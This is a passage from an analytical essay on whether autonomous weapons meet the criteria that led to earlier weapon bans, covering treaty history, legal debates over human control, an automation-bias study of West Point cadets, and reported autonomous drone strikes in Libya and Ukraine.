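These studies are mostly about what makes a restriction succeed rather than why states wanted it, so they cannot rule out harm as a motive. A government may want to ban a weapon because of the injuries it causes but fail because its rivals refuse. Watts still treats the general legal principles, including those on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate weapons, as the "primary indicators" of whether regulation will succeed.

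Three of the studies give military value the most weight, or close to it, in explaining which weapons were banned. Crootof quotes a scholar who wrote in 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". He was referring to the Hague conferences, which condemned expanding bullets and bombing from balloons but allowed high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes. The five-year ban on bombing from balloons came up for renewal in 1907, after the Wright brothers had flown, and France, Japan and Russia did not ratify the new version.

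The history of submarines is similar. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required a submarine to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. But a submarine depends on stealth and has no room for captives. According to Crootof, every state with submarines except Japan broke these rules in the Second World War.

Air raids on cities killed enormous numbers of civilians, and early bombs were hard to aim, so aerial bombing met both criteria about as well as cluster munitions do. Yet it remained legal, subject to rules on targets, which is strong evidence that the two criteria together are not sufficient for a ban.

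Military value also helps to explain why incendiaries are restricted less strictly than gas. Watts argues that burning liquid is one of the few weapons that can reach soldiers in bunkers and trenches. Gas can reach them too, but it works more slowly, lingers, and may blow back on the side that released it. In his view, the First World War showed that gas would not win wars, and states soon agreed to restrict it.

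Scharre and Lamberth argue that many more armies would use gas if usefulness were all that mattered. Even the threat of gas forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and vision and make it harder to aim. They attribute the restraint partly to the suffering gas causes and partly to fear of reprisal. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas.

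The value of a weapon is also open to argument, so this explanation is difficult to test. Rosert and Sauer recount that before the campaign of the 1990s, soldiers regarded anti-personnel mines as effective and indispensable. Campaigners then argued in published studies that mines had little offensive value and hardly affected the outcome of wars. Mines may have been banned because they had little value, but people who already wanted a ban also went looking for evidence of this.

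States give up a weapon more readily if they have a substitute. The ban on blinding lasers still allowed armies to use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily, and American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq in 2006. Crootof concludes from this that the laser ban is a weak precedent for autonomous weapons, some of which can do things no other weapon can, such as react faster than a person.

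**Ease of definition.** A simple rule is easier to follow during a war. Scharre and Lamberth contrast "no gas" with the rules on submarines and bombers, which allowed some attacks but not others and broke down under pressure. The bans on mines and cluster munitions also sound absolute, but their drafters put the complicated exceptions into the definitions.

But negotiators write those definitions, so a clear line may result from the will to ban a weapon as much as it causes the ban. In November 2007, Russia told a CCW meeting that states had not agreed on what a cluster munition was. Six months later, by Borrie's account, 107 governments adopted a treaty that defined the term. Russia, China, the United States and some other major users or producers of cluster munitions had stayed out of those negotiations.

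Autonomy may be harder to define than any of these weapons. Rosert and Sauer describe it as a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that may vary from task to task. Two drones could look identical even if only one selects its own targets. Crootof adds that outsiders may be unable to tell whether anyone has broken a ban.

An agreement should be easier to reach when only a few states have to join it. This fits several Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and something similar applies to blinding lasers, which no army had deployed when they were banned. It does not fit cluster munitions, because at least 77 countries had stockpiles and at least 34 had produced the weapons when states were joining that treaty, according to Docherty. Nor does it fit nuclear weapons, which very few states have, because none of those states has accepted the ban. The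 number of possessors affects how hard a ban is to negotiate, but it is a poor guide to which weapons states will ban.

Campaigners can stigmatize a weapon that was long accepted. Soldiers had accepted mines for decades before the campaign against them began publishing field hospital data and photographs of people who had lost limbs. The campaign also compared mines with weapons of mass destruction, which also threaten large numbers of people, kill indiscriminately and tend to escape control. Rosert and Sauer report that the campaign presented civilians as the likeliest victims "despite data to the contrary". More recent counts do show that a large majority of victims are civilians, but the claim may have gone beyond the evidence available at the time.

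The campaign's comparison is one case where control clearly influenced a ban. It supported an argument about harm by linking mines to weapons that people already feared. Rosert and Sauer accept that concern for controllability motivated some earlier bans, but they consider it a weaker legal basis than the established rule against indiscriminate weapons.

Stigma is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ban. Governments banned blinding lasers after expert meetings and quiet persuasion, with little public outcry. Incendiary weapons remain legal, although pictures of burned Vietnamese children made them notorious. Stigma can also follow a ban. Crootof notes that military manuals now tend to describe biological weapons as unlawful because they are indiscriminate, instead of citing the treaty. Today's revulsion at a banned weapon is therefore uncertain evidence of why states banned it.

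Harm remains relevant under all of these rival explanations. Armies simply stop buying the many weapons that are ineffective, whereas states write treaties against weapons whose injuries they find objectionable. States seem to give up those weapons mainly when the loss of military capability looks bearable. Campaigns can change how states judge both the harm and that loss. Lack of control helps to identify weapons that will injure civilians, but it has not been enough to produce a ban.

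This makes autonomous weapons a difficult candidate for a ban. In 2015 Crootof found that only one of her eight factors, an active civil society campaign, favoured banning them. Support among governments has grown greatly since 2014, when only a few states called for a ban. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for states to complete their discussions "with a view to future negotiations", according to Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. However, the vote does not commit any state to give up a weapon.

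### The withdrawals since 2025

Recent treaty withdrawals test the two criteria because they show what happens when a weapon's military value rises and its effects stay the same. By May 2026, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had left the mine ban treaty, and Lithuania had also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ukraine suspended its participation in the mine ban treaty in July 2025, which the clinic considers unlawful. All six governments cited national security.

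Harm and lack of control alone don't explain why five states left the mine treaty, since neither gave them a new reason to leave. Their expectation of war had changed. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and invaded Ukraine on a large scale in 2022. Once these governments thought they might have to fight, they began to see a disadvantage in accepting a ban that did not bind their most likely enemy.

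The withdrawals fit well with Scharre and Lamberth's argument that military value matters most and that states keep to restrictions largely because they expect others to do the same. The withdrawals fit the stigma explanation less well, because the mine ban was the leading example of a treaty whose moral force was supposed to restrain even states outside it.

The original concern about harm may have been sincere, because a government can believe mines do unacceptable damage to civilians and still decide that an invasion would be worse. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if one side in a war believed it was losing because it had kept to the rules.

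The cluster munitions treaty has lost fewer members than the landmine treaty, partly because fewer exposed states had joined it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland never joined. Borrie counted Finland in 2008 among the countries that most wanted to keep their stocks.

Danger from Russia does not fully explain which states left the treaties, either. Norway also borders Russia, but it started the negotiations that led to the cluster munitions ban and had left neither treaty by May 2026.

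## Whether autonomous weapons lack human control

Every autonomous weapon lacks human control by definition if "control" means that a person picks each target. The meaning that best fits the older treaties is that the person who activates a weapon can foresee and limit what it will do. In that sense, whether an autonomous weapon lacks human control depends on the weapon and on where people use it.

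The disagreement is about when an autonomous weapon strikes, whom it hits and how long it stays dangerous, not about how far its warhead's effects spread.

### What the user does not choose

According to Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020), with many weapons a commander specifies where and when force will fall, but with an autonomous weapon the commander specifies what to strike, and sensor readings determine the place and time. A gunner who shells a crossroads at noon may not know who is there, but does know where and when the shells will land. Someone who sends a munition to look for armoured vehicles within ten kilometres doesn't know where in that area it will strike, or when.

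This is a serious legal problem because the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and nobody makes that judgement after activation. The ICRC concludes that users must assess every strike the weapon might make before they switch it on. In its view, the assessment must cover anything that might trigger the weapon across the whole area and period in which it will be active, and allow for changes users could reasonably foresee. The ICRC counts each person or object the weapon engages as a separate attack, so a commander could not judge a week of strikes as a single attack. It acknowledges that views differ on this point.

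How hard it is for an autonomous weapon to identify a lawful target depends on the target. An army might requisition a civilian lorry in the morning to carry troops and return it in the afternoon. The lorry is a lawful target only while the army is using it, but its shape and heat signature stay the same all day. A tank or a military radar keeps its military character, and a submarine's sonar signature is hard to confuse with a merchant ship's. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. People's status can change even faster than a lorry's, because a soldier can surrender within seconds.

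The ICRC's language has become stronger. In 2025 it said that users "likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike. The ICRC (2026) says that the user "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck". The later claim is too strong for some weapons. A crew that knows of only one radar within reach of a radar-seeking munition can be fairly sure what the munition will hit.

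### Machine learning and swarms

For an autonomous weapon to hit only what its user intends, its target profile must describe only military objectives, its sensor must measure the surroundings accurately, its software must match the readings to the profile correctly, and its warhead must hit the selected object. Engineers can inspect each of these steps in a simple radar-seeking weapon, but machine learning makes the matching step hard to inspect. A neural network trained on thousands of pictures of tanks contains no written description of a tank that a lawyer could read to see whether a school bus might fit it.

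The ICRC says that using a weapon nobody can understand or predict is "tantamount to blind firing". This objection covers two problems that need different remedies.

One reason to doubt that humans control autonomous weapons is that the weapons' neural networks may be opaque. But if engineers stop training a network before they deliver the weapon, the network doesn't change afterwards. Testers can show it many images and count its mistakes, much as a doctor can know how often a drug works without knowing why. The count is a good guide only if the test images resemble what the weapon will encounter, and smoke, snow or a tarpaulin over a lorry could cause errors that never came up in testing.

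The other problem is that if the software goes on learning after activation, the test results describe an earlier version of the weapon. The ICRC says that a state must repeat its legal review whenever learning alters how a weapon selects or engages targets. No lawyer could do that in the middle of a mission, so if a weapon learns in this way, its review could not be kept up to date.

Swarms add another difficulty because their drones react to one another, so the group may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single drone. According to the ICRC, commanders could know such behaviour only as a set of probabilities tied to the conditions they expect. The ICRC doubts that commanders could reasonably anticipate the effects, and thinks that weapons of this kind based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

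Artillery crews have always worked with estimates of how widely their shells will scatter, so relying on probabilities can't be the whole objection. But those estimates come from firing many shells, and error rates from a test range are a weaker guide for a swarm than for a gun because the enemy will try to deceive the swarm. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

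Some limits on a weapon work even when its software is opaque. Crootof points out that a weapon's program constrains what it can do, even if the weapon learns. A drone might also have a separate timer that forces it to land after 20 minutes, or a boundary it cannot cross. Its user might not know what it would strike but still know where it could strike and when it would stop. That gives the user enough control when the drone is flying over an empty stretch of sea, but not when it is flying over a town.

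### How far the comparison with landmines holds

Anti-personnel mines are the strongest precedent for a ban based on control, so the case for banning autonomous weapons on that basis depends largely on how closely they resemble mines. The two are alike in that the victim sets them off. A briefing by the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute that studies the law of war, begins with the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's remark that if the lethal decision is purely automatic, the only person who directly causes the death is the victim. This is as true of someone whose body heat triggers a drone as it is of someone who steps on a mine.

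The law on mines also requires human judgement before the mine goes off. Under the CCW's 1996 rules, several duties that normally apply to an attack apply when soldiers lay the mine. The ICRC cites this to support its view that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates the weapon.

Crootof would not call a mine autonomous, because autonomous weapons "select among" possible targets using information they have gathered, while simpler devices are merely triggered. The distinction matters to engineers, but it is less clear that it matters for control. Although extra processing may reduce mistakes, the user does not choose who gets hit in either case.

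The comparison is weakest on how long the weapon stays dangerous, since a small drone's battery soon runs out. But this limit applies only to some designs. Crootof describes a project to develop a ground robot that would gather plant matter for fuel on long missions, and a sensor-triggered weapon that waits on the ground could last much longer than one that has to stay in the air.

Some autonomous weapons are harder to control than mines because they move. Soldiers can map a minefield, fence it and warn people to keep out, but they cannot fence off a hundred square kilometres that a drone is searching. Such a drone may pass over more people in an hour than come near a mine in a year.

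Better sensors should help, because a pressure plate responds to a child and a soldier alike, while a radar or heat sensor can use a much narrower target profile. But they help the user only if someone has measured how often they are wrong. Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* examines three sensor-fused munitions already in service (SMArt 155, BONUS and the Sensor Fused Weapon) and finds that the extent to which a civilian vehicle's heat might set them off "has not been made clear".

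A user may also be able to switch off an autonomous weapon after deploying it. An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical new version of the PARM, an older German anti-tank mine with a fibre-optic trigger cable. The new version would combine several sensors with machine learning, and soldiers could switch it on and off through an encrypted network. This would give them more control than the old mine does, at least while the network was working.

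That condition is demanding, because armies want autonomy partly for times when communications fail. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, list jamming and cyberattacks on the link to the operator among the main reasons for building such weapons. Recall is therefore most likely to fail in the conditions the army bought the weapon for. The ICRC would require any weapon that its user cannot monitor and deactivate to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, and a backup mechanism.

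A supervised munition that flies for ten minutes has little in common with a mine except how it is triggered. A munition that can search for days without a radio link shares more of a mine's faults, with the added problem that it moves.

### The case that people remain in control

Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College, argue that people still exercise judgement over an autonomous weapon's attacks, but do so earlier. In their account, someone decides what the weapon may attack and sets the thresholds at which it must hold fire. For example, a commander might decide that destroying a tank is worth a risk to at most one civilian, and the weapon would not attack if its sensors indicated that more were at risk. A commander then decides whether those settings suit the place and the moment. That commander is responsible for the result, and would break the law by, for instance,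 sending an imprecise weapon into a city where excessive civilian harm was likely.

Other weapons also act some time after the human decision. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles, which may spend a long time in flight. But its target is fixed before launch, so the commander is uncertain only about what may have changed there. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, chooses its target after the human decision.

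The leading legal defence of autonomous weapons supports only tightly limited ones. Schmitt and Thurnher recognise that their argument weakens as time passes after a person last programs the weapon, because the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows and the decision to use the weapon becomes less reasonable. For instance, an army may have studied when people in a village go to market, but those habits change. They also hold that a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers must stay within areas free of civilians, and arguably must have a time limit too. Crootof accepts that a commander can answer for a weapon that strikes soon after launch, but concluded in 2015 that armies could not lawfully send the autonomous weapons that existed then on long missions or into unknown surroundings.

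Ford (2020), then a US assistant secretary of state, argues in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* that judgement during a weapon's development and deployment may often matter more than control at any given moment. He gives the example of a modern fighter pilot, who sees the battle largely through software. If the display shows that an enemy aircraft is about to fire, the pilot will almost certainly shoot first, with no independent way to check. Ford suggests that people accept this partly because skilled engineers put so much judgement into the sensors and software.

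Ford adds that armed forces have long used deep-sea mines, anti-tank mines and ships' guns that respond to a set signature, and "the sky hardly fell". He leaves out anti-personnel mines, which most states have banned even though soldiers also exercise judgement in laying them. His examples support autonomy where the signature is distinctive and few civilians are nearby. The uses he goes on to defend, such as a tank battle in the desert or a fight between underwater vehicles, also meet those conditions.

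Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, tries to make early judgement more rigorous. Commanders would write an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients set out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. They would first rehearse the weapon's behaviour in simulation, slowed down for weapons that react faster than people can and sped up for vessels that cruise for long periods while little happens. This would let them think without the pressure of combat.

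Devitt leaves open whether such weapons can be predictable enough, and accepts that a directive might not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. The medical comparison is also limited because a patient's directive governs the patient's own body, whereas other people would suffer if a commander's rehearsal missed something. Devitt, who now publishes as Conroy, warned a Red Cross conference in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy 2024) that systems built on machine learning "can be very unreliable". She thought autonomous weapons could be highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviour, as with Phalanx-type guns.

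All these writers stress that someone will be held accountable for the outcome. Accountability matters for justice, but it is not the same as control, since a commander can also stand trial for releasing germs that nobody can contain.

### When the human check is nominal

Under supervision, a person can approve or stop each strike, so they don't have to foresee everything at launch. How much control this gives them depends on the time and information they have. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, sends its operator a recommendation, and according to Crootof the operator has seconds to approve it. The Phalanx can fire unless someone intervenes. Formally, Iron Dome is under human control and the Phalanx is autonomous, but Crootof doubts that the difference means much when approval has become a "rubber stamp". She would treat a weapon as effectively autonomous unless the operator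 has time to consider what the target is, how much it matters militarily and who else might get hurt.

Even when there is time for a human check, it can be meaningless if the person trusts the machine too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 the cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had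 done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

The main analysis covers the algorithm's advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check it against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
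| Did not follow correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the third row adjust for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The last row is hard to interpret, because people may have stuck to an answer out of confidence in themselves rather than distrust of the machine.

Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why the cadets did better, though their design cannot prove it. Even with training and a picture in front of them, the cadets accepted about one in twelve of the machine's errors. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the label had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so soldiers might defer just as much to a system whose testing their army had exaggerated.

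The experiment concerns advice, not autonomous weapons, and nobody was under fire. The supervisor of an autonomous weapon must instead notice when something is going wrong and stop it. The experiment could not measure how often people fail to act because no alarm has sounded, which may be the more serious risk with a weapon that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of this general kind with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Crootof adds that attention declines as one person monitors more systems, which is a problem for anyone supervising a swarm.

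People also make fatal mistakes by ignoring machines. In 1988 the computers on the American warship Vincennes correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. Schmitt and Thurnher cite this case and another from 1994, in which American fighter pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi ones and destroyed them. So leaving a decision to people doesn't guarantee that it will be correct. But these cases don't show that nominal supervision amounts to control. If the Phalanx is under human control, it is because its crew can predict what it will shoot at over open sea, not because someone might press a button in time to stop it.

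### A worked example of control by limits

Limits on area and time are the main alternative to supervision, and simple arithmetic shows what they can do. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. Suppose an army sends out munitions to destroy military lorries, with enough warheads to strike everything that matches the target profile. The expected number of wrong strikes is:

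civilian vehicles encountered × chance that a civilian vehicle falsely matches the profile

Each square kilometre contains 20 civilian vehicles at any moment, and new traffic replaces them every hour. The chance of a false match is 0.1 per cent per vehicle.

| | Long search | Short search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 100 km² | 1 km² |
| Time | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Civilian vehicles present at once | 2,000 | 20 |
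| Sets of traffic encountered | 6 | 1 |
| Civilian vehicles encountered | 12,000 | 20 |
| Expected wrong strikes | 12 | 0.02 |

Both columns describe the same weapon, which ignores 999 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles. On the long search it still hits about a dozen civilian vehicles. If the area also held ten enemy lorries and the munitions destroyed them all, more than half of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles. The short search would produce about one wrong strike every 50 missions. To make the long search as safe as the short one by improving the sensor alone, engineers would have to cut the false-match rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 600,000.

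However, 600 short searches over similar traffic would also produce 12 wrong strikes, since the limits do not make the weapon more accurate. They help because a person must decide again before each mission, and can choose a time and place where the enemy is present and civilians are few. An army that launched short missions automatically, one after another, would lose most of this benefit.

The false-match rate is the least reliable number in the calculation because it probably varies between vehicles. If 1 per cent of the traffic were a civilian pickup that looked like an army model and always triggered the weapon, those pickups alone would account for 120 wrong strikes on the long search and 0.2 on the short one. Traffic can also change without warning when people flee a battle.

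The formula also counts only mistaken matches. It leaves out the people standing next to a lorry that the weapon has identified correctly, and it does not weigh the risk to them against the value of destroying the lorry. It also does not address the moral objection to killing without a human decision.

### Which autonomous weapons fail the criterion

Weapons that keep changing how they select targets after activation most clearly lack human control, because nobody can know in advance what they will do. The same is true of a swarm with unpredictable group behaviour, and of an opaque weapon that nobody has tested in conditions like those it will face. Confining such weapons to a small area with no civilians could make them tolerable, but the user would still not know what they would strike there.

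A predictable weapon can still lack human control because of how people use it. For example, a munition with a well-understood heat sensor lacks human control if it searches busy roads for hours with no radio link. Autonomous weapons that target people probably lack it almost everywhere, since no one can judge at activation who will have surrendered or been wounded by the time of the strike. Anti-vehicle mines lack it when they stay live after the soldiers who laid them have left, even though most states still allow these mines.

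The weapons most likely to meet the human control criterion are those that respond to a distinctive military signature, for a short time, in a place the user knows. Examples include a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea, a radar-seeking munition sent against a radar the crew has already located, and a sensor-fused munition fired at a column of tanks on an empty road. None of these weapons meets the criterion everywhere. The radar-seeking munition, for example, might fail near a civilian airport if its sensor could not distinguish the airport's radar from a military one.

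Whether a particular weapon is under human control depends on how often it mistakes civilian objects for targets, under what conditions its maker and user tested it, and what limits they will set on its use. The maker and user hold this information, and without it outsiders have no good way to check an army's assurance that its weapon is under control.

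## Whether autonomous weapons harm civilians unacceptably

Campaigners predict that autonomous weapons will kill many civilians. Some roboticists and the United States government think such weapons could spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed. For years neither side could cite actual casualties. The war in Ukraine has now produced a little direct evidence, and much more about a closely related weapon, the small drone that a pilot steers by camera.

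### Why machines might kill more civilians

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) sets out the pessimistic view. To tell a fighter from a civilian, a person often has to judge someone's intentions from clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language. Human Rights Watch doubted that programmers could reproduce this skill, especially where fighters hide who they are.

Proportionality is more demanding, because an attacker must weigh civilian harm against military advantage as a "reasonable military commander" would. Software might be able to estimate the harm. Military advantage is harder to assess because it depends on circumstances, such as whether the enemy needs a particular bridge that day. One defender of autonomous weapons, quoted by Human Rights Watch, accepted that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future. Weighing the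 harm against the advantage is harder still, because there is no common measure for the two.

Schmitt and Thurnher propose that a commander weigh military advantage against civilian harm beforehand and give the weapon a limit on civilian risk. Human Rights Watch replies that whether a strike is proportionate depends on conditions at the time. Suppose a commander accepts a risk to one civilian to destroy a tank that is shelling his troops. If the crew abandons the tank before the weapon arrives, the limit is too high, but the weapon will still apply it unless a programmer foresaw the case.

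Autonomous weapons could also harm more civilians by letting an army launch more attacks. A pilot usually flies one drone at a time, so the supply of pilots limits the number of attacks, and autonomy removes that limit. If software made half as many mistakes per attack as pilots do, but the army attacked ten times as often, it would harm five times as many civilians.

Getting the hardware for autonomous weapons would not delay an army for long. A minicomputer that investigators have found in Russian drones sells from $249, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (2026). In 2023, Ukraine bought thousands of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a live camera. It bought 1.5 million in 2024, and its factories could make 4.5 million in 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Deadly Drones*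 (2025).

### Why machines might kill fewer

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons could follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do, though he expects them to make some mistakes. Fear, anger and the wish for revenge lie behind many battlefield crimes, and a machine feels none of them. It also has no life to protect, so an army could program it to hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. Its sensors may work better than human eyes in smoke or darkness.

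The United States made a related case to the CCW expert group in 2018, in a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. It put less weight on emotion and more on information and accuracy. Its examples included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that helps commanders notice nearby civilians or predict a strike's effects, and automated targeting that makes strikes more accurate. Some of these benefits do not require autonomous weapons. Software that warns a commander about a school still leaves the commander to choose the target, so that example supports using artificial intelligence in war more than it supports letting weapons select targets.

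Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that some experts go further and say future weapons should be required to carry such software. A weapon with a camera and a trained recognition program can at least check what it is about to hit, while an artillery shell hits whatever is there.

The two sides are partly comparing machines with different things. Human Rights Watch asks whether a machine could do what the law requires of a careful commander. Arkin asks whether it could do better than real soldiers, and the experts Kramer mentions ask whether it could do better than a shell. A weapon might fall well short of the careful commander and still kill fewer civilians than artillery does. The comparison with real alternatives seems the right one for the harm criterion, which concerns who gets hurt. But it supports the case for autonomous weapons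 only if armies use them instead of something worse, not in addition to it.

### Whether better technology would answer the objection

Recognition software has improved greatly since 2016. A CSIS report, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), found that the range at which Ukrainian systems recognise targets had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. These systems can identify tanks, artillery, other vehicles and infantry, and their designers train them to spot decoys. Human Rights Watch's claim that it was "not credible to assume" anyone would solve the problem of distinction now looks too confident as a forecast about computing.

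The software on a cheap drone is still far simpler than the best software available. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for Ukrainian drones, told NPR (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026) that his AI is very different from the kind that runs in data centres.

Better recognition also does not settle who is a lawful target. *Deadly Drones* reports that in the Kherson region of southern Ukraine, Ukrainian soldiers have travelled in unmarked vehicles that look like civilian ones, and Russian soldiers have used civilian cars and clothes. A sharper camera would not show which car has soldiers in it. The weapon would need information about where the car had come from and who had been seen getting in, and would have to treat the passengers as civilians if it lacked that information. Engineers may eventually achieve some of this.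 If they did, and could show that it worked under battle conditions, the objection about distinction would be much weaker.

The objection about proportionality would weaken less, because it is partly about how much a civilian life should count. Sensors can't measure that, so people would still have to decide it.

Human Rights Watch has another argument that does not depend on technology. It expects armies to buy autonomous weapons for deserts, the deep sea or missile defence and then use them in populated areas, as happened with cluster munitions. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a lawful strike on a military target alone in a desert, but armies used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Ships' guns are a counterexample, since crews have mostly kept them to the narrow purpose they were built for. But small drones are easier to move than guns bolted to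 a ship, and one that can find a lorry in a desert can be launched over a town the next day.

### What autonomous weapons have done so far

In much of what the press calls AI warfare, a person still chooses the target. Some software only recommends targets, and an operator decides whether to fire. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons. An operator may defer to the software too readily, as some of the West Point cadets did, but any resulting deaths are evidence about weak supervision, not about weapons that select targets themselves.

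Lock-on guidance is much more common in Ukraine. A pilot finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. CSIS found that this raised the share of FPV drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit that once needed eight or nine drones to destroy a target may need one or two. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January and that a person decides whether to use it, Hindustan Times reports. Such guidance should mean fewer stray drones, but it also makes an attack on a bus more reliable if the pilot marks one.

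Azhnyuk says image recognition lets a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one, so a drone with lock-on guidance and one that selects targets may differ only in their software. This is one reason so few autonomous attacks have been confirmed.

**Libya.** In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that one side in Libya's civil war had hunted down retreating forces and supply convoys with remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish drone. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage. Its wording does not support the claim that made it famous, that this was the first case of a robot killing people on its own. The "or" leaves open which weapon made any particular attack, and the panel described only what the autonomous weapons could do without a data link. Lieber Institute's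 *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems killed anyone. The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). The UN passage mentions no civilians among the targets.

In 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told *New Scientist* about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front at Bakhmut with orders to attack whatever they found. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal qualifies the account with "if true" and notes that Ukraine's rules, which Kokhanovskyy wants changed, forbid fully autonomous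 targeting at the final stage. McAuliffe (2026), in *Lethal algorithms*, questions whether the drones selected their own targets, because reports describe them as pre-programmed. Even on Kokhanovskyy's account, the test provides little evidence about whether such drones can distinguish civilians from combatants. He told the magazine that after a launch "we know everything will be dead", which suggests the army relied on there being no civilians in the area.

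The strongest evidence concerns a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to Kramer, Russian operators sent the drone towards a particular petrol station, and its software then selected a target there, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such software killing civilians.

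The claim rests mainly on Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war, but they had physical evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six gave off no radio signals. That rules out a remote pilot, although the same would be true of a drone flying to fixed coordinates. The evidence for target selection is the code, which Ukrainian experts say listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise. The experts could read the code because the computer was not encrypted. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia, the manufacturer, confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) observes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

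If the account is right, an autonomous weapon killed three civilians, but it is less clear that autonomy caused their deaths. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. An army that trains software to find propane tanks and then sends it to a petrol station in a city has already chosen to attack a civilian object, which the law forbids, unless the station was serving the military. The software did not mistake a civilian object for a military one or select the people who died. Hindustan Times reports that the drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. A pilot might have avoided the wall, or might have hit the tanks and killed more people. But autonomy certainly removed any chance for someone to see the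 people and turn the drone away.

Governments could also dispute whether the drone was autonomous. Under the CCW chair's interpretation of September 2026, a weapon need not count as autonomous if people have identified the particular formation it attacks, and a government might say that the drone's operators had picked the petrol station as the target. McAuliffe calls the drone's autonomy partial. The drone qualifies as autonomous under the ICRC's definition because it matched sensor readings to a profile and nobody chose the object.

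Other weapons of this kind are in use. According to McAuliffe, Russia has flown a drone called the V2U since early 2025, and versions recovered late that year had no equipment for communicating with an operator. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested target-selecting drones in Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the analyst Rob Lee said in December 2026 that Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv and that automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors. He did not give the error rate, which both predictions depend on.

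The record of civilian harm is far longer if mines count as autonomous weapons, as they do under the ICRC's definition. In early 2025, officials and medical staff in two regions reported that drones were scattering sensor-triggered anti-personnel mines in populated areas near the front. One of these mines killed three civilians in a yard in the Kharkiv region on 9 March 2025, according to *Deadly Drones*, the same number as died in Zaporizhzhia. The public record contains one well-described strike by an autonomous weapon that uses cameras and software.

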